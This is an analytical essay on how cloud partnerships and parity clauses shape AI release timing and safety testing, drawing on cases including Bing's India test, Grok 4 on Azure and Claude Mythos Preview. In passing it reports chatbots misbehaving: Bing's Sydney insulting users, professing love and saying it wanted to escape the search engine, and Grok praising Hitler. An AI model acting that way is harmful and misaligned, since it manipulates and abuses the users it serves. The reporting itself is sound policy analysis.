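A parity clause requires a developer to offer its models through a partner on the same terms, or at the same time, as through its own service. One cloud company, which FTC staff did not name, sought several kinds of parity from its partner. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's own service. It also wanted the same features, customer support, terms of service, regional availability, prices and marketing. It wanted the developer's salespeople to earn as much from a sale through the cloud as from other sales, so they would have no reason to steer customers elsewhere.

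Those were requests, but staff found that at least one partnership effectively required parity between the partner's cloud and the developer's own API. The developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. It also could not use substantially better models to attract customers to its own service.

A cloud company has a fair commercial reason to want new models at the same time as the developer's own service. It pays for data centres and a sales force, and if the newest model always appeared on the developer's service first, the customers who spend most on AI might move there and stay. Simultaneous release removes that risk and still lets the developer sell to anyone.

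A first-release right is stronger because the partner gets the model before others do. Microsoft has had such a right over OpenAI's products since April 2026, with some exceptions. The right may put Azure ahead only of other clouds, or also ahead of OpenAI's own service. If it also puts Azure ahead of OpenAI's own service, OpenAI would have much less opportunity to test a model on its own customers first.

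FTC staff did not name the partnership, and the clause may have ended since 2024. They wrote that the partnership "effectively" required parity, which suggests they inferred the ban on earlier release from a more general duty to keep the two services equal.

### A four-week trial under a parity clause

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to 1% of the users of its own service on 1 March, fix any problems that appear, and let its cloud partner sell the model on 29 March. The clause that FTC staff described would prohibit this, because the model would be on the developer's own service four weeks before it reached the partner's cloud.

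A trial of this kind finds faults that internal testing misses. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and the developer's staff hold 20,000 test conversations, the chance that they see the fault at all is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

A trial with a million conversations would produce about ten dangerous answers, enough for the developer to notice a pattern. If the developer instead launched everywhere at once and the two services handled 20 million conversations a day, they would produce about 200 dangerous answers on the first day.

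The developer can instead test internally for four more weeks and launch on both services on 29 March, but it would probably still miss the fault. It can also ask the partner to waive the clause, or include the partner in the trial so that a few customers on each service get the model on 1 March. A shared trial would keep the two services equal, though the developer might not be able to read the conversations on the partner's cloud. A trial with 50 invited testers also might not count as a release under the contract.

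Parity can delay a release as well as hurry it, because two services that must launch together have to wait for whichever company is ready last. If the developer is ready on 1 March but the cloud company's safety team needs until 15 March, the developer has to keep the model off its own service for two more weeks. With several partners, it would have to wait for the slowest. Everyone else would lose sales in the meantime, so the slowest partner's reviewers would come under pressure to finish.

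A developer might want to keep a risky feature on its own service, where it can read suspicious traffic, and leave it out of the version on a cloud where it can't. A strict duty to offer equally good models on both would forbid that unless it had an exception for safety. FTC staff do not mention such an exception.

### The Bing test in India, 2022

Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's models and could run them itself, so it could offer one to users without waiting for OpenAI to release it. In 2022 it tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until March 2023.

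The test became widely known through Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI's governance division in April 2024. He told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body meant to review new models before release. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Kokotajlo had heard at least part of this from others.

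Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that further research had shown that Bing ran a small test that "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Some newspapers, including the NZ Herald, had already reprinted the first version of the story, which contained only the denial.

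Microsoft confirmed in its correction which model it used and that it did so without prior approval. The correction doesn't confirm how the board found out, or that the board should have stopped the wider release. If Shaw gave his first answer in good faith, Microsoft's own spokesman could not easily find out what the company had tested on the public, well over a year after the test.

Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. But Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. The companies may have reorganised or renamed the board later. Either way, an early version of the model had reached some members of the public before the review.

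Microsoft's small early test gave a useful warning, which the company either missed or did not do enough about. According to Digital Trends, Microsoft tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia, and on 23 November 2022 someone complained on its support site about rude replies from a chatbot called "Sidney". Fortune (2023) also found that users in India seemed to have seen the chatbot's troubling behaviour months before Western journalists did. The rude replies may have come from a model other than GPT-4, since Microsoft only "mixed in" results from GPT-4. But the complaint came 11 weeks before Microsoft launched a chatbot with very similar faults.

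Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. That winter he had told them that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. On this account, the nonprofit board that was supposed to supervise OpenAI knew less than Microsoft did about how people were already using OpenAI's best model.

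### Bing Chat and OpenAI's warning, February 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat as a limited preview on 7 February 2023. OpenAI had urged it beforehand to go slowly, warning that reducing the number of inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report recounted by TechYes. Within days the chatbot was insulting users, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape from the search engine.

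Microsoft emphasises its precautions, including test attacks on its own application and a release in stages. In a paper on the new Bing that April, Microsoft (2023) said the chatbot based its answers on highly ranked web pages and linked to them so that users could check. This would make factual errors less likely but do little to prevent other unwanted behaviour, such as the chatbot saying it loved a user.

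Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended testing the product on the public in February 2023. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he said, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The four-week trial supports his point that some faults appear only in public use. But a company that needs public use to find faults should also be ready to act on them, and Microsoft already had complaints from its earlier tests.

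Unusually, Microsoft's customers also used GPT-4 before OpenAI's own customers did, and without knowing what it was. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's technical documentation, so Microsoft took about six months to release it and OpenAI took about seven to release it under its own name.

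This is the clearest case in which a partner seems to have released a model earlier than its developer wanted. The warning is known only from press reports, and OpenAI's leaders later had an interest in appearing to have been more cautious than Microsoft. It is unclear whether OpenAI asked Microsoft to wait or only told it what to expect. OpenAI itself had launched ChatGPT ten weeks earlier without telling some of its directors.

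### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo concerns a decision made inside OpenAI, which announced the model in November 2023, a year after the complaint about Sidney.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition played at the Musk trial in May 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what the two men were saying was "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

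Murati's testimony is strong evidence that Altman's account differed from Kwon's. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood a lawyer's advice. It does not establish that OpenAI released the model without a review, because Murati could have sent it to the board after speaking to Kwon. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, his expert on nonprofits, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on how directors should respond, and the jury never ruled on whether Altman had done this.

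Some press accounts merge this dispute with the India test. The Next Web wrote that Altman had falsely claimed legal clearance for "the GPT-4 Turbo launch in India". But Microsoft ran the India test with an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, before GPT-4 Turbo existed, and nobody has claimed that OpenAI's lawyers cleared it. The two episodes also support different conclusions. Microsoft bypassed the joint board in India, but in the later dispute Altman allegedly tried to bypass it, and there is no sign that Microsoft asked him to. If anything, the joint review was a check on OpenAI that came from Microsoft's involvement.

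### Grok 4 on Azure

In 2025 Microsoft seems to have slowed the release of another developer's model. It had added DeepSeek's R1 to Azure very quickly, and it added Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in time for its own developer conference in May. In July, Grok posted praise of Hitler on the social network X, and xAI launched Grok 4 a few days later.

Harikrishnan (2025) reports in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model*, based on people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft's staff spent July attacking Grok 4 to find its weaknesses and found serious problems. Microsoft then planned a private preview for a few business customers and set no date for general release. It made Grok 4 more widely available on Azure in late September, nearly three months after xAI had launched it.

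If the account is right, a platform company can act as a second reviewer and refuse to release a model, at least through its own channel. The public could still use Grok 4 through xAI and X during the delay. Microsoft had little to lose by waiting, because it had no large investment in xAI, its customers had other models to choose from, and Musk was suing it. It had much more to lose from delaying an OpenAI model. Microsoft had timed the earlier release of Grok 3 to suit a conference, which suggests that its caution over Grok 4 was due in large part to the public scandal.

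### Permission to publish weights

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI is "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". Anyone can download the weights of such models. The word "now" implies that Microsoft's rights previously restricted these releases. But OpenAI had already published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that August, so either the earlier terms allowed some open-weight releases or Microsoft had agreed to these two.

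Microsoft had a commercial reason to object to open weights. Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, which makes an exclusive right to sell it worthless. Amazon began offering OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on the day they came out, although it could not sell OpenAI's other models at the time.

The companies have not published the capability criteria. The criteria may set a ceiling, so that OpenAI can give away its weaker models but not those that compete with what Microsoft sells. A ceiling might also improve safety by keeping the most dangerous models from being copied without limit. But a ceiling designed for safety could differ greatly from a commercial one. For example, a small model that was unusually good at biology might seriously threaten the public even if it had little effect on Azure's sales.

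A partner's commercial interest can hold back the release of a model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. This gives the public some protection, but only by accident, and the public would lose it if Microsoft came to see free models as good for its cloud business. Withholding the weights also keeps outside researchers from studying the model closely.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

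On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems before others had models of similar ability.

Anthropic's named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, along with the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, several security firms, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The launch partners therefore included every large platform company that had invested in Anthropic.

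There is a good reason for that, unrelated to investment. These companies make the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that most people use, so repairing a flaw in them protects a very large number of people. Neither Apple nor the Linux Foundation was one of Anthropic's main investors. Anthropic's choice looks justified on security grounds, but it also gave Amazon, Google and Microsoft early experience of a rival's strongest model, while smaller software companies outside the programme had to wait.

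The release is evidence that a dependent developer does not have to sell its best model as soon as it can. Although Anthropic owed its cloud suppliers very large sums, it gave up revenue from general sales for about two months, until it launched Fable 5 with added safeguards on 9 June. Safety may not have been the only reason, since limiting access to an expensive model also saves scarce compute.

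It also shows how a developer can stage a release without breaking a parity clause. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but participating customers could use it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. No partner got the model later than another.

### The argument that dependence hurries releases

Critics of these partnerships often suggest that a developer that depends on a platform company will release its models earlier and test them less. The argument has four premises:

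1. Partners gain when a model comes out sooner.
2. They are able to press the developer for an earlier release.
3. The developer gives in.
4. The time saved comes out of safety testing.

All four conditions must hold for the same release. If each held for 80% of releases, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41%.

**Partners gain from early releases.** A partner with a licence or a revenue share starts earning money when a model goes on sale, and an early launch may win customers from a rival. Nadella testified that Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had worked out well "because we took the risk", Bloomberg reported. In February 2023, he told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

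But a partner also shares the damage if a launch goes badly. Suppose releasing a month earlier earns the partner 2 but adds a 5% chance of a scandal in which it would lose 30. The expected loss is 1.5, so the partner prefers to release early. If it would lose 60, the expected loss is 3 and it prefers to wait. Microsoft hurried with Bing Chat, when it had a small share of the search market and little to lose, and waited with Grok 4. Neither calculation includes harm to people who are not the partner's customers, unless they can make it pay. A partner with a competing model may also gain if the developer is late.

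**Partners can press for a release.** A partner can attach conditions to funding or, as in a hold-up, threaten to withhold something the developer can't replace. A partner with its own licence and a copy of the weights may not need to press, as Microsoft showed in India. The evidence that partners influence the developer's own schedule is much weaker. The parity terms that FTC staff described govern when a cloud company gets a model relative to others, not how soon the developer must finish it. Nobody has published a contract that gives a platform company the right to set a release date, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have several suppliers they can play off against one another.

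OpenAI seems to have accepted Microsoft's decisions in 2022 and 2023. If Kokotajlo is right, the joint board let Bing go ahead after learning of the unapproved test. He also said OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. When a lawyer asked her about compute, which OpenAI needed most from Microsoft, she said it was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

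Campbell's testimony fits the argument, but it would also fit a company whose own leaders wanted to sell more. There are also counterexamples, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. It isn't clear that OpenAI gave in to Microsoft over Bing Chat, because Microsoft may not have needed its consent. OpenAI still waited five more weeks before releasing GPT-4 itself.

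**When time is short, developers cut testing.** This premise has the best evidence. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). Some members of the safety team felt pressed to rush through a new testing procedure to meet the launch date, and OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began, the Sun Journal reported. A year later, testers had only a few days to test OpenAI's o3, according to Storyboard18, which summarises a report based on eight people's accounts. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

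The number of days spent on testing is an imperfect measure, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. A developer can also save time in other ways, such as by leaving out a feature or starting with fewer customers. Still, people inside the company, who were in a position to know, thought the testing was too short.

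These accounts do not blame a partner, however. OpenAI's own leaders chose GPT-4o's launch date, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Storyboard18 attributes the haste with o3 to competition.

The timing also counts against the argument that dependence on Microsoft was the main cause of shorter testing. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier both when OpenAI spent seven months preparing GPT-4 and when it gave testers nine days for GPT-4o. By the time of o3, in April 2025, Microsoft had relaxed that exclusivity and OpenAI had other investors, yet testers still had only days. If the argument were right, testing time should have been shortest at the start and grown as OpenAI found other partners. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used the seven months to improve GPT-4 as well as test it. But the number of strong competitors clearly grew between 2022 and 2024.

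### Whether competition would hurry developers anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to be first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The "enmity" between teams, e, is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

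In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If n teams all choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains δse/μ. The cost is that its own AI is less safe if it would have won anyway, which comes to δ/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, at

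s = μ/(ne),

or at 1 if that is smaller. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, and no partner has pressed anyone to hurry.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capability. In a race between two teams, the leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average level of safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. A cloud company that hosts several developers could therefore make the race more dangerous by letting each one know how far the others have got. There is no public evidence that any cloud company has done this.

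The race model leaves out a lot. Developers release many AI models rather than one, and most faults are far less serious than a disaster. A company with a bad AI model also loses customers, which gives it a reason to be careful even in a race.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked at those reasons in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In most industries, customers, courts and regulators keep standards up by penalizing companies for unsafe products. The three argued that these pressures may not be enough for AI, because customers can't easily judge a model's safety and lawmakers struggle to keep pace. Each company might then prefer that everyone take more care, but none wants to be the only one to slow down. Brundage later led OpenAI's AGI readiness team and left in October 2024 as the company was disbanding it.

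Many people at the companies now describe their position in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a debate inside OpenAI over how fast the race could safely go, in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Companies have some interest in blaming rivals for their own haste, but the events of 2024 and 2025 support that explanation.

But competition would have been weaker without the partnerships. OpenAI could not have kept up with Google without Microsoft's compute, and Anthropic needed Amazon's and Google's. In the model, when a platform company funds another competitor, the number of teams (n) rises and every team chooses less safety. If the investments raised the number of serious developers from two to five, the partnerships account for the whole fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even if no partner ever asked for an earlier release date.

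Partners could also reduce the pressure to release models quickly. Askell and her co-authors thought that companies find it easier to cooperate when each gains something from the others' success. Amazon owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it should care less than either of them about which one releases a model first. It could require a minimum testing period for every model on Bedrock, including its own, so that no developer selling there would lose Amazon's customers to a faster rival. Microsoft and Google would have to do the same, or a developer in a hurry could launch with them instead. However, competition authorities might object to an agreement among the three largest cloud providers unless a regulator imposed the rule.
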